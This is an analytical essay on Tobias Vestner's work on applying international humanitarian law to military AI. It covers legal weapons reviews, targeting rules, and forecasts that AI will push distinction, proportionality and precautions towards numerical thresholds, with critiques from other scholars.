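# Tobias Vestner on applying international humanitarian law to military AI

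## Who Tobias Vestner is and which rules his work concerns

Tobias Vestner is a Swiss and German lawyer and security researcher who writes about artificial intelligence in war. He works on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how armed conflicts are fought. He asks how a state can obey IHL when software helps choose targets, and whether using such software changes the law itself. He works at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation supported by the Swiss government that teaches officials, hosts diplomatic dialogue and gives policy advice. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he has been head of its Security and Law Programme since September 2016 and director of its Research and Policy Advice Department since March 2022.

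He came to the subject through government work. In 2010 and 2011 he was a legal trainee in the Law of Armed Conflict Section of the Swiss defence ministry, where he trained officers in IHL, according to his GCSP staff profile, *Dr Tobias Vestner*. He then spent three years on arms export policy at the Swiss economics ministry and took part in the UN negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty. He has been a reserve legal adviser at the Swiss Armed Forces Staff since October 2016. He received a doctorate in international relations and political science in 2024.

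His main texts on military AI, in order:

- Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, a 2021 article, ask whether states' existing checks on new weapons suit AI.
- Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, follows AI through strategy, doctrine, plans, rules of engagement and orders.
- Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, predicts that AI will push the targeting rules towards numbers.
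- Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), a December post with Nicolò Borgesano, draws lessons for AI from reviews of cyber weapons.
- Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a July article with Simon Cleobury, favours a UN working group on military AI.

Most of Vestner's theory is in the 2024 working paper, the final version of which appears in a book with a 2026 imprint date. The paper is mainly a forecast and uses the words "likely" and "plausible" throughout. In his work on legal review, a state's assessment of whether using a new weapon would break international law, he mostly explains what the law already requires and how states should adapt their procedures. In his work on diplomacy, he makes recommendations. Readers who don't distinguish between these will mistake some of his predictions for statements of law.

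His reserve post helps to explain the questions he asks. Soldiers don't work directly from treaties but from rules of engagement, which tell them when and how they may use force. Vestner notes that military legal advisers usually draft these rules, that the rules combine law with political and military aims, and that soldiers often get only a memory card with a simplified version. So lawyers already turn broad law into short instructions, and then into shorter ones, without computers. Vestner proposes a further step, in which rules of engagement could supply limits for programmers to build into an AI system, such as a geographical zone, a list of permitted tasks or a time check. He presented the findings to the Swiss Armed Forces College in October 2022, before the paper came out.

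### The targeting rules in a single strike

Suppose a drone films men carrying long crates into a shed at night, and the local commander suspects it is a weapons store. A family lives next door, and a market across the road opens at 8 a.m. The rules on whether the commander may order a strike are mainly in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty. Some states, including the United States, have not ratified it, but its core targeting rules also bind them as customary law, which develops from practices that states follow and accept as legally binding.

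The first rule is distinction, which allows a party to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who directly participate in hostilities, and military objectives. For a building, Article 52(2) sets a two-part test. The shed must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Vestner explains that lawyers read "definite" as excluding hypothetical or purely political gains. Rockets in the crates would easily satisfy the first part. If the enemy drove the rockets away on Tuesday, a strike on Wednesday would probably fail both parts.

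But the crates may hold roof tiles. Article 52(3) covers this kind of doubt. When it is unclear whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. AP I does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, and Vestner finds no clear customary rule on this either.

It is also difficult to judge whether the men with the crates are lawful targets. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or sickness). A civilian neighbour helping them is a lawful target only while directly participating in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL, has proposed three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause enough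 harm, must cause it directly, and must be linked to the fighting on behalf of one side. Vestner calls this guidance controversial and singles out the third condition as hard to establish because it depends so much on what the person seems to intend.

If the shed does hold rockets, the family next door is still protected, but its presence does not rule out the strike altogether. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm (deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property) would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so if the order was excessive given what the commander knew at the time, the fact that the family happened to be away that night does not excuse it.

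No treaty defines "excessive". The ICRC's commentary on AP I at one point suggested that very extensive civilian losses would always be excessive, whatever the military advantage, and critics answered that the treaty text contains no such limit. In Vestner's judgement, an expert meeting that the ICRC convened in 2016 did not clarify the rule much.

Precautions apply from the planning stage until the weapon lands. The attacker must take constant care to spare civilians and every feasible step to avoid or reduce harm to them. For the shed, the commander might keep the drone overhead for another hour, ask a second source about the crates, pick a smaller warhead, or strike at four in the morning when the market is empty. If a second store in open country offers a similar advantage, the commander should choose that one. If children walk into view, the attack may have to stop. What counts as feasible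 is open to interpretation, since a telephone warning might save the family but also give the enemy twenty minutes to move the rockets.

The usual test for judging the commander afterwards is whether a reasonable commander, acting in good faith on the information available, could have made the same decision. This is called the reasonable commander standard. A commander who strikes the shed and finds roof tiles has not broken the law by that fact alone, but is in a much worse position after leaving unread a report that the shed belonged to a roofer. Two careful officers could watch the same footage and reach opposite decisions, and both could be acting lawfully.

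Vestner calls this standard "relatively subjective", which could mislead. He also cites the ICRC commentary, under which the evaluation must rest on good faith and common sense, and other writers who require competence as well as honesty. Sincere belief is therefore not enough. The standard still allows a fairly wide range of acceptable decisions, which is all he needs for his argument.

### Why the rules are open-textured

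Lawyers call a rule open-textured when its key words, such as "definite", "doubt", "excessive" and "feasible", leave the hard cases to judgement. Vestner gives two explanations, one more flattering to states than the other.

One reason is practical. The law is meant to balance military necessity against humanity in situations that are dangerous, confused and never quite alike, so commanders and soldiers need rules they can grasp quickly and carry from one battlefield to the next. A rule that fixed a tolerable number of civilian deaths per rocket would be precise, but it would give absurd answers when the facts changed, for example if the rockets were rusting rather than about to hit a city.

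The other reason for the law's vagueness is political. Vestner says plainly that states do not want to be constrained by clear and rigid law, and this matters for all his later predictions. Better sensors and data might gradually clear up vagueness that comes from complicated facts, but if states also value the freedom that vagueness gives them, some will resist precision even when technology makes it possible.

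### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A military could use AI in the strike on the shed in two ways. An AI decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. It might flag the shed from drone footage, rank it against forty other buildings and suggest a munition, and the commander would then approve or reject the strike. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A crew might launch one over the district to look for rocket lorries, and nobody would approve the particular lorry it hits.

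Decision support and autonomous weapons differ legally in when a person applies the rules. With decision support, a commander still judges a particular target, the civilians there and the time of the attack, at least formally. People who use an autonomous weapon have to make their judgements before launch, about a class of targets and an area. How much judgement a commander actually exercises when working from machine recommendations is a question of human control, and it affects who is responsible for a mistake.

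For years, most of the debate was about autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems had received comparatively little attention. In diplomacy, too, a group of governmental experts has dealt with lethal autonomous weapons since 2016, while the UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in general only in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's paper for that meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), concentrates on software that supports decisions to use force. It leaves autonomous weapons aside because the organisation already campaigns for a separate treaty on them. Vestner's targeting chapter covers both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, from tools that sort imagery to systems that engage targets under minimal supervision.

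The argument applies to recent practice. During a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system. Human Rights Watch reports that its promoters, who have an interest in its success, said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. In the war, US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, together with Anthropic's language model Claude. According to Human Rights Watch, the combination helped to identify priority targets and select munitions. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped to identify and prioritise around 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Because many officers work in parallel, the average does not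 show how long anyone spent on a given target, but it shows why people ask whether the precautions described above can keep up.

On the first day of those strikes, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite a *Military Times* investigation which found that Maven had probably processed stale data that still listed the site as a military compound. The software's role in the error is less certain. Maria Tolppa, a researcher at NATO's cyber defence centre, writes only that "some" believe AI-assisted analysis informed the mistake, in a September overview for the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026). An outdated entry on a paper target list could have led to the same strike, but software can spread such an entry further and faster before anyone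 checks it. The main legal issues are verification, which is the first of the precautions, and the presumption that a school is a civilian object.

Vestner starts from a mismatch between loose targeting rules and the precision that AI needs. AI, he writes in the 2024 working paper, "requires precise guidance and delimitations". Someone therefore has to represent the rules as technical parameters, which means turning qualitative judgements into numbers. A commander may feel fairly sure that a shed holds weapons, and that is enough under the law if a reasonable commander could have felt the same. A program that identifies weapons stores needs a score and a cut-off, and a person has to set the cut-off before the drone is launched. Vestner expects this demand for exactness to make targeting procedures more mechanical and the legal concepts more numerical, which he calls mechanisation and objectivisation.

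The premise clearly holds for an autonomous weapon, which must act on whatever limits its makers and users have set. It is weaker for a decision-support tool, which can pass a score to a commander who then weighs it as loosely as before. Vestner allows for this by tying the shift to how far armed forces hand qualitative judgements over to AI. Machine learning complicates the premise further because such systems learn from examples. Their exact criteria may come from the labels that an engineer put on a few thousand training images of sheds, and no legal adviser may ever have looked at them.

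## Reviewing an AI system's legality before it is used

Before a commander can use AI software, the state has to decide whether its forces may use it at all. Article 36 of AP I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". According to Goussac and Liivoja (2025), in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some governments negotiating AP I wanted an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support and states agreed that each would carry out its own reviews.

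### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states are party to AP I. The United States and Israel are not, though both review weapons as a matter of national policy. Lawyers disagree about whether international law requires them to do so.

One argument relies on customary law, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains why such a custom is hard to prove. So many states have joined the treaty that few non-parties remain whose conduct could show a separate custom. A court might infer a custom from the wide membership itself, but fewer than twenty countries are known to conduct reviews, so most parties probably neglect the duty. The United States has also said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, say the duty "arguably" binds all states but don't argue the point at length.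 Vestner and Borgesano leave the question open and see some evidence for a narrower customary duty. The case that Article 36 as a whole is customary law looks weak.

Common Article 1, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, offers a better basis. It obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and the ICRC said in 2019 that a duty to review new weapons follows from this. Buchan agrees but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It concerns only IHL, while Article 36 covers all international law that binds the state, and it requires review before a weapon enters service rather than from the first study. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, see an advantage for AI in Common Article 1, which can cover software that changes in service because it does not mention "new" weapons or stop at first use. If both readings are right,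 which is possible because they are compatible, a state outside AP I could start its review later than a party would, but it could not ignore what an update did to the system afterwards.

### What an ordinary review asks

In *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons* (2022), Michael W. Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, lists three questions that an American reviewer asks about a weapon. Does a specific rule ban or restrict it? If not, is its intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury? And is it inherently indiscriminate? A rifle passes this review easily, but the reviewer does not ask whether firing it at a particular house would be proportionate, because the soldier has to judge that at the time.

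The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not imagine every possible misuse. Approval can come with conditions. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer might allow against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

Article 36 reviews cover "means" of warfare, which Buchan takes to include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He therefore counts Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly propose people and buildings as targets, as means of warfare, even though humans make the final decision. Software that only helps a ship navigate is not covered.

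US policy, as Meier described it in 2022, requires legal review only for weapons and weapon systems. He discusses three Army systems, TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM, which turn sensor data into targets and match them to weapons. In a 2020 demonstration, they cut that process from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. None required a legal review, because a commander still chose whether to attack. Under Buchan's reading, a party to AP I would have had to review all three.

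### Vestner and Rossi's argument

Vestner and Rossi conclude that states must adapt their review practice to AI. They argue first that if an AI system is used in relation to targeting, the review must also test it against the targeting rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The person who fires a rifle applies those rules. A system that sorts lorries into military and civilian does part of that person's job, so the reviewer has to check how well it sorts them.

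The 2021 article applies legal review to any AI system "used in relation to targeting". The 2025 post with Borgesano refers more narrowly to systems that "autonomously perform" targeting assessments. A program that ranks buildings for an officer clearly meets the 2021 description but perhaps not the 2025 one. The 2021 wording is the better guide, since a program that regularly misidentifies schools as barracks endangers civilians even if an officer approves every strike.

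A reviewer then has to predict what the system will do, which is difficult with AI. Goussac and Liivoja note that such systems can be opaque, perform worse when conditions differ from their training data, and be corrupted by an enemy who tampers with that data. Buchan adds that a system may do well in tests for reasons nobody can explain, in which case its compliance may be "more luck than judgement".

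Vestner and Rossi assign this problem to verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specifications, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. Engineers generally do this work before the lawyers begin their review. For systems that keep learning, Vestner and Rossi also discuss "runtime verification", which they describe as gaining support. The state would certify the system for a limited set of scenarios, and the developers would then monitor it in operation and report to regulators, who could order corrections. Because monitoring can catch a fault only after it appears, the first certificate has to limit what the system may learn between checks.

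The third step joins the legal work to the technical work. Once someone has translated the law into technical specifications, engineers can test, for example, whether software distinguishes a rocket lorry from a milk tanker at dusk from three kilometres away, within a stated error rate. But whoever chose the vehicles, the light and the error rate has already decided much of what the software will treat as a lawful target. Vestner and Rossi therefore argue that the technical and legal assessments ultimately become one.

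This is persuasive as a description of the work, because if lawyers first see the system after testing, the engineers will already have settled most of the legal questions. But the two assessments can still differ. Verification shows only that the software meets its specification, which may misstate the law. A system could pass every test and still be unlawful because someone defined "military vehicle" too broadly.

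Goussac and Liivoja treat a review as legal advice that decision-makers receive alongside technical, operational and ethical advice. If the lawyers find the expected use unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using the system. A merged assessment could hide the finding inside an overall score, which is a reason to keep the legal conclusion separate. Lawyers can write the specifications with engineers and still sign a separate opinion.

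### Choices for the reviewer

Vestner and Borgesano draw practical guidance from reviews of cyber weapons, because states have already had to review software that changes quickly. A reviewer must first decide what to examine. In cyber practice, tools capable of causing harm and destruction need a weapons review, while tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict do not. Civilian software needs a review when a state acquires it for use in war.

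That works for malware that wrecks a power station, but it is less helpful for a program that only recommends targets, since the program destroys nothing itself. Goussac and Liivoja prefer a functional approach, in which the state asks whether international law regulates anything the system does. The law clearly applies if the system helps decide whom to attack. This approach is easier to apply to decision support because it avoids a long argument over whether the software is a "means" of warfare.

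A state that builds its own AI system should start the legal review at the conception stage and continue it through design and testing. A state that buys a system should review it while considering the offer, before it signs.

A buyer cannot rely on the seller's review, even if the seller is another state. Buchan warns that sellers may make impressive claims that don't hold up in practice, and that the buyer may combine the product with weapons the seller never considered. A classifier trained on desert footage may also do badly in a wet northern forest, so even an honest review by the first owner may be of little use to the second. The buyer will often need test results that the manufacturer regards as trade secrets, and it has far more leverage to demand them before it pays. Assaad and Dorsey therefore want states to make proof of compliance a condition of purchase.

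The hardest choice is when to review a system again. Vestner and Borgesano borrow a test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. The test requires a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that leave the system's operational effects the same. They admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

Suppose a state has approved a classifier that marks rocket lorries in drone footage, and its engineers then retrain it. They test both versions on 10,000 vehicles, of which 500 are rocket lorries. The old version misses 100 lorries and wrongly marks 100 civilian vehicles. The new version misses only 20 lorries but wrongly marks 150 civilian vehicles. The classifier's operational effects have changed, because it now puts 50 per cent more civilian vehicles on the target list. It therefore needs a new review,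 even though accuracy has risen from 98 to 98.3 per cent and the developer might call the update minor.

Other updates are easier to judge. If the engineers shrink the software to fit a cheaper drone and it marks exactly the same vehicles in the same tests, the change is minor. Training it to mark pick-up trucks as well is a significant change, even if the software marks them accurately, because no lawyer has considered that class of target.

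Nobody can know whether an update to an AI system is minor until someone has measured its effects, so deciding whether the system needs a new legal review depends on technical evidence. A sensible procedure would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every retraining and agree beforehand which results require a new review. This would also narrow a disagreement about continuous review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, while Buchan argues that only a "material change" triggers the duty to review. Routine testing would keep the weapons under regular scrutiny, as Australia intends, without requiring a full legal opinion after every retraining.

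Systems that learn during a mission are harder to review. The ICRC warned in 2019 that if a weapon changes how it functions after activation, the earlier review would in effect become invalid on deployment. A state can avoid this by freezing the software before each mission and retraining it only at base, though the system then adapts more slowly.

A system's use can also change while its code stays the same. Assaad and Dorsey point to Maven, a tool for analysing video that its operators later adapted for targeting. They argue that such a change can require a new review. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, for instance if it joins a new treaty.

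### Responsible-AI principles

Many governments have also adopted principles for "responsible AI", such as reliability, traceability and human accountability. The GCSP started a project to study what these principles mean and how they relate to law. According to GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles*, nineteen experts attended a legal workshop in June 2022, and a technical workshop followed in November. The project also led to the *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), a series of posts that Vestner introduced with Sean Watts of West Point.

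Vestner's *The Nexus between Responsible Military AI and International Law* (2022) treats the principles for responsible military AI as policy, which does not bind states as law and must not contradict it. The principles can still help states obey the law. For example, a reliability standard supports a legal duty because an unreliable system risks violating IHL. However, Vestner thinks the principles are too general to do this without detailed procedures. A state may also set itself a stricter standard than the law does, such as forbidding certain actions unless an operator takes part in the decision, even if it believes that IHL allows them. It can later abandon that policy on its own, whereas NATO's principles are harder to change because the allies adopted them by consensus.

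Vestner also expects the principles to influence the law over time. If states act on them consistently, their conduct may help to clarify existing rules. A new customary rule would form only if states also believed they were legally bound to act this way. In 2022 he found that neither the practice nor the belief was firmly established.

Vestner and Rossi suggest in their 2021 article that guidelines from states and industry could form part of new guidance for legal reviews. Meier, writing in the same symposium, warns against making the review responsible for ethics, because the Army requires reviews only at set points in procurement, lawyers are not trained as ethicists, and many AI systems never get a review. Buchan also says that Article 36 does not require a check against responsible-AI principles. These positions are compatible if reviewers use the guidelines as a source of evidence.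 For example, a traceability rule may require a developer to keep records of its training data, which help the reviewer. Failing to keep them would breach the rule but would not make the weapon unlawful.

### When an approved system is used unlawfully

Assaad and Dorsey raise a serious objection to relying on reviews. They argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36. The problem in Gaza lay more in how the Israeli military used them, particularly in how many targets the systems produced and how quickly.

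A proper review already covers a system's expected use. If a military plans to generate hundreds of targets a day and give analysts little time to check them, the reviewer should assess that plan along with the software. Buchan applies this to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspects to their homes. This use obviously endangers families and neighbours, so he says a review must warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. But a reviewer can assess expected use only if the military describes its plans honestly, and those plans may change once a war begins.

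Another option is to review a system for a specific operation. Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and links the review to the duty to take precautions. Vestner and Borgesano suggest this as a useful model for AI. A legal adviser could then consider the city where the system will be used, the current data and the number of analysts on shift, which a ministry lawyer could not have known two years earlier.

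Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI in an operational review, or be able to reach engineers who have it. They also work under time pressure. An operational review would therefore work best as an addition to the earlier one, with the ministry's experts setting conditions that the adviser in the field can check quickly. For example, if the ministry approved a classifier only for open country in daylight, the adviser could object to its use in a city at night without understanding its neural network.

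Some questions are beyond both kinds of review. Goussac and Liivoja stress that a review applies existing law and cannot create new standards, such as how much human involvement the law should require. Two states can review the same weapon carefully, reach opposite conclusions because they interpret IHL differently, and keep both reviews secret. In 2019, the ICRC supported stronger reviews but said they could not replace internationally agreed limits on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

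## Applying distinction, proportionality and precautions through AI

After a state has approved an AI system, its forces must still obey the targeting rules each time they use it. Vestner argues that applying these rules through AI will gradually change them. Whenever a force hands a task to software, someone has to describe the task in data and code, which makes the procedure more mechanical even if the code copies exactly what officers did before. He calls this mechanisation, and he does not think it necessarily reduces people's role.

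Software needs exact limits, so applying these rules through AI leads to their objectivisation. Vestner expects the reasonable commander standard to shift towards statistical certainty, with probability thresholds set in advance. An officer watching the shed with the crates would then ask whether its score exceeds the threshold.

Vestner builds on a 2014 suggestion by the international lawyer Marco Sassòli that AI might lead to a clarification of IHL. Sassòli did not specify which concepts AI would affect or how, and Vestner tries to do so for eight of them.

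He also considers whether the numbers would apply only to machines. Masahiro Kurosaki, another international lawyer, has written of a "special computer law of targeting", which would leave human decisions under the old standard. Vestner thinks this is possible but less likely, because commanders who work with scores every day will come to rely on them and an army will find it simpler to use one set of definitions. If a force wants machines to meet a stricter threshold than people, Vestner would put that in doctrine, tactical directives or rules of engagement and keep the legal concept the same for both.

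### Distinction as a set of scores

Vestner expects states to give numerical values to an object's contribution to military action and to the military advantage of destroying it. Software could simulate an attack and estimate how much equipment the enemy would lose, or how far friendly troops could then advance. Systems that rank aircraft and ground targets by threat already exist. But a threat score covers only part of the legal test. A lorry carrying rockets may score highly even if it is trapped behind a collapsed bridge and destroying it today would achieve very little.

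Direct participation in hostilities is harder to score. Vestner thinks an observer can objectively establish two of the three conditions in the ICRC's guidance, which are how much harm the act is likely to cause and whether it causes that harm directly. The third condition is the act's link to one side in the conflict. Here he predicts that forces will infer intent from behaviour by defining in advance which patterns of movement or contact count as participation. He compares this to "signature strikes", in which a force attacks people who fit a behavioural profile without knowing who they are.

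Vestner concludes that the technical grounds for judging direct participation in hostilities by objective criteria already exist. The technology can match people to a profile, but this does not show that the profile captures the legal test. A man who shoots at soldiers to stop them killing his family may look exactly like one who shoots at them to help the enemy when both are seen through a drone's sensors. The ICRC's guidance distinguishes the first man's self-defence from direct participation.

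In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), Renato Wolf, a legal scholar in Australia, draws a distinction that Vestner's account needs. Wolf separates features that make someone a lawful target from proxy features, which merely tend to go with them. Carrying munitions for an armed group may make someone a lawful target. Changing phones every few months is a proxy, and many civilians do it. A system can combine ten weak proxies into a fairly strong one, but the result is still a probability that the person meets the legal test.

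The law has traditionally relied on common sense and good faith to judge whether a fighter is *hors de combat*. Vestner notes a more objective test, under which the person must need medical help and commit no hostile act. He expects software either to ignore a wounded fighter's intentions or to infer them from behaviour, and points to trials in which systems recognised surrender from signs such as raised hands or a white flag. Ignoring intentions might protect some wounded fighters better, because they would not have to prove that they had given up. But a system that looks mainly for signs of surrender will miss an unconscious fighter, who cannot give any.

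### What an 80 per cent threshold allows

Doubt is the easiest concept to express as a number. In case of doubt, AP I presumes civilian use, and people likewise count as civilians. Vestner says armed forces will have to define the level of certainty at which doubt ends. He gives 80 per cent as an example, though no treaty or customary rule contains that figure. He also infers a floor of 50 per cent from what doubt means, because below it the uncertainty would be greater than the certainty.

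Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, about as many as AI-assisted systems reportedly helped to prioritise in one day of the Iran war. Each has a score of exactly 80 per cent, and the scores are well calibrated, so 80 per cent of the targets with that score are lawful. About 200 will be civilians or civilian objects, compared with about 500 if every score were at the 50 per cent floor. In practice many targets would score above the 80 per cent threshold, so a well-calibrated system should get at most 200 wrong on average, but a badly calibrated one could get many more wrong.

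Fifty per cent is therefore too low to be useful as a legal minimum. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that a house is a weapons store still has a great deal of doubt in the ordinary sense of the word. At most, 50 per cent is the point below which nobody could claim to be convinced.

Wolf uses the same error rate as Vestner's 80 per cent example, two wrong targets in every ten, but describes it as high and says a further precaution would bring a large humanitarian benefit at that rate. If a better set of features halved the errors, it would remove 100 wrong targets from the list of 1,000. If the system had started with one error in 100, the same improvement would have removed only five. So a force that defined "no doubt" as Vestner's 80 per cent might stop checking at an error rate where Wolf thinks more checking is most worthwhile.

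Raising the threshold makes a force miss more of the enemy, which Wolf also illustrates. Suppose people who show every feature in a profile are lawful targets 99 per cent of the time, but only half of the real targets show every feature. A force that insists on a full match will rarely hit a civilian by mistake, but it will miss half of the real targets. If it accepts a 90 per cent match, it will find more of them but wrongly select more civilians.

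Vestner says thresholds may vary with the situation, the target and the expected collateral damage. A force might accept 80 per cent for a lorry on an empty road and demand 98 per cent for a flat in a tower block. This answers the complaint that 80 per cent is too low for some attacks, but it weakens the idea that numbers will make the law more determinate. Somebody has to set the thresholds and decide which one applies to each attack. With enough thresholds, these decisions would involve most of the discretion that commanders have now, and a staff officer or programmer would have exercised much of it months before the attack.

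Meeting an accuracy threshold at one stage also does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole attack. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets covers every stage at which a mistake could endanger civilians, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to finding the right person on the day. He gives the example of a force that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective and then bombs from so high that the pilot hits a similar factory nearby. Suppose software classifies people correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a second system then finds the right person 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 72 per cent of the attacks will reach a correctly classified target.

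### Weighing civilian harm

The best evidence for Vestner's forecast is that armed forces were using computers to estimate civilian harm long before the current wave of AI. The US method, collateral damage estimation, has five levels of assessment and draws on test data, past strikes and models of weapons' effects. It can estimate how many civilians are likely to be killed or injured. One US program estimates who lives in an area from the types of vehicles there. The commander then decides whether the expected harm is acceptable.

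Jessica Dorsey, who co-wrote two of the works discussed above, is much more critical of this history. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), she points out that the models often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects. For example, if a strike cuts the power to a hospital, the estimate may leave out patients who die days later.

Dorsey also describes the United States' "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior for approval. The values were not meant to define what was proportionate, but Dorsey argues that they anchored commanders' judgement, so that a death toll below the cut-off came to seem normal. This supports Vestner's view, against Kurosaki's, that the use of numbers spreads to human decisions. But the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018,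 which shows that armed forces can abandon a number after using it for years.

Estimating harm is still easier than deciding when it is excessive. Vestner's main example here is a model from *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and colleagues, 2022). It breaks military advantage into parts, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy, gives each a weight, and compares the total with the harm to civilians. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) builds the idea into a design for a whole targeting system.

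The 2023 model first lists the possible results of an attack. It multiplies the value of each result by its probability and adds up the products, which gives an expected military advantage and an expected effect on civilians. A coefficient, *p*, then marks the ratio at which harm becomes excessive. In simplified form, the attack is proportionate if

expected harm ≤ *p* × expected military advantage.

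In the shed example, with invented scores, destroying the rockets is worth 10 and there is a 60 per cent chance that they are still inside, so the expected advantage is 6. There is a 70 per cent chance that the family next door is away and the strike only damages the house, which counts as a harm of 1. There is a 30 per cent chance that the family is at home and dies, which together with the damage counts as 21. The expected harm is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 21 = 7. If *p* is 1, the limit is 6 and the attack is disproportionate. If *p* is 1.5, the limit rises to 9 and the attack passes on the same facts.

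The arithmetic is simple once the scores exist, but Zurek and his co-authors say the hard part is valuing the harm and the advantage. They ask whether killing a health worker is worse than killing a farmer, and how destroying a museum compares with destroying an occupied hotel. Experts could write a formula for such values, or people could score many examples for a machine-learning system to imitate. Either way, the values would depend on people's moral judgement.

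The published formula also has a mistake. It uses a civilian score that falls as harm rises, and an attack passes if its military advantage is no greater than *p* times that score. Taken literally, an attack could fail because it brought more military advantage for the same harm. The paper's verbal description makes the intended test clear, and the formula is easy to correct. But the sentence Vestner quotes from the 2022 model has the same form, and he does not comment on it. Lawyers who approve such systems will need to check the formulas as well as the explanations.

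The choice of *p* also raises a legal problem. Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* quotes the view that the rule "is not a balancing test nor a scale resting at equilibrium". Harm that slightly outweighs the advantage is not automatically excessive, so setting *p* at 1 would misstate the law. A higher value would avoid that error, but AP I does not specify one, and States would probably find it very hard to agree on one. Critics have already rejected the ICRC commentary's much vaguer upper limit on civilian losses, and the US *Law of War Manual* says that the comparison does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis. Individual armed forces may well adopt private coefficients, but a common one seems much less likely.

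### A cut-off for precautions

Vestner's last concept is feasibility. He suggests that forces could calculate how likely a precaution is to succeed and weigh this against its military disadvantages, such as losing surprise or exposing their own troops. They may treat a measure as not feasible if it both has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicts sharply with military needs. The 20 per cent figure is again only an example.

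Even so, a precaution should be judged by how many people it could save as well as by its chance of success. Suppose a commander can delay a strike, with a 15 per cent chance that a crowd of 40 people will leave in time. The delay would save six lives on average. Another precaution has a 90 per cent chance of saving two people, or 1.8 lives on average. If both are burdensome, the commander could skip the first but not the second under the 20 per cent cut-off, although the first would save more than three times as many people on average.

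Wolf's test avoids this problem. He treats a precaution as feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, and he measures the benefit mainly by the number of civilians it would spare. Vestner could reach the same result by lowering the cut-off when more people are in danger. But the force would have to estimate the lives at stake to know how far to lower the cut-off. It could then compare that estimate directly with the military disadvantage, so the cut-off would only add a risk of error.

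### Objections to the forecast and to the numbers

Vestner predicts that armed forces will quantify the law, but he does not urge them to adopt any particular figure. Many objections to quantification therefore do not refute his prediction, although they would be strong arguments against a government using his examples as policy.

Dorsey, for one, argues that proportionality requires judgement in context and that relying too much on computation may displace it. This is a good reason not to let a coefficient decide whether an attack goes ahead, but her history of military quantification, which begins with the Vietnam War, suggests that armed forces might do so anyway. Gunneflo and Noll, in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, give a further reason to expect this. They argue that proportionality and AI decision support both rest on cost-benefit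 analysis, so the legal rule already lends itself to quantification.

Dorsey's argument does affect Vestner's stronger claim that using AI will ultimately transform the "nature and meaning" of the legal concepts. If Dorsey is right, a commander who just follows a threshold has failed to make the assessment that the law requires. If many commanders did the same, there would be many violations, and the law would change only if states came to accept the practice as a correct reading of the rule. Such acceptance is hard to show while states keep their thresholds secret. Vestner's prediction about how forces will behave is therefore better supported than his prediction about how the law will change.

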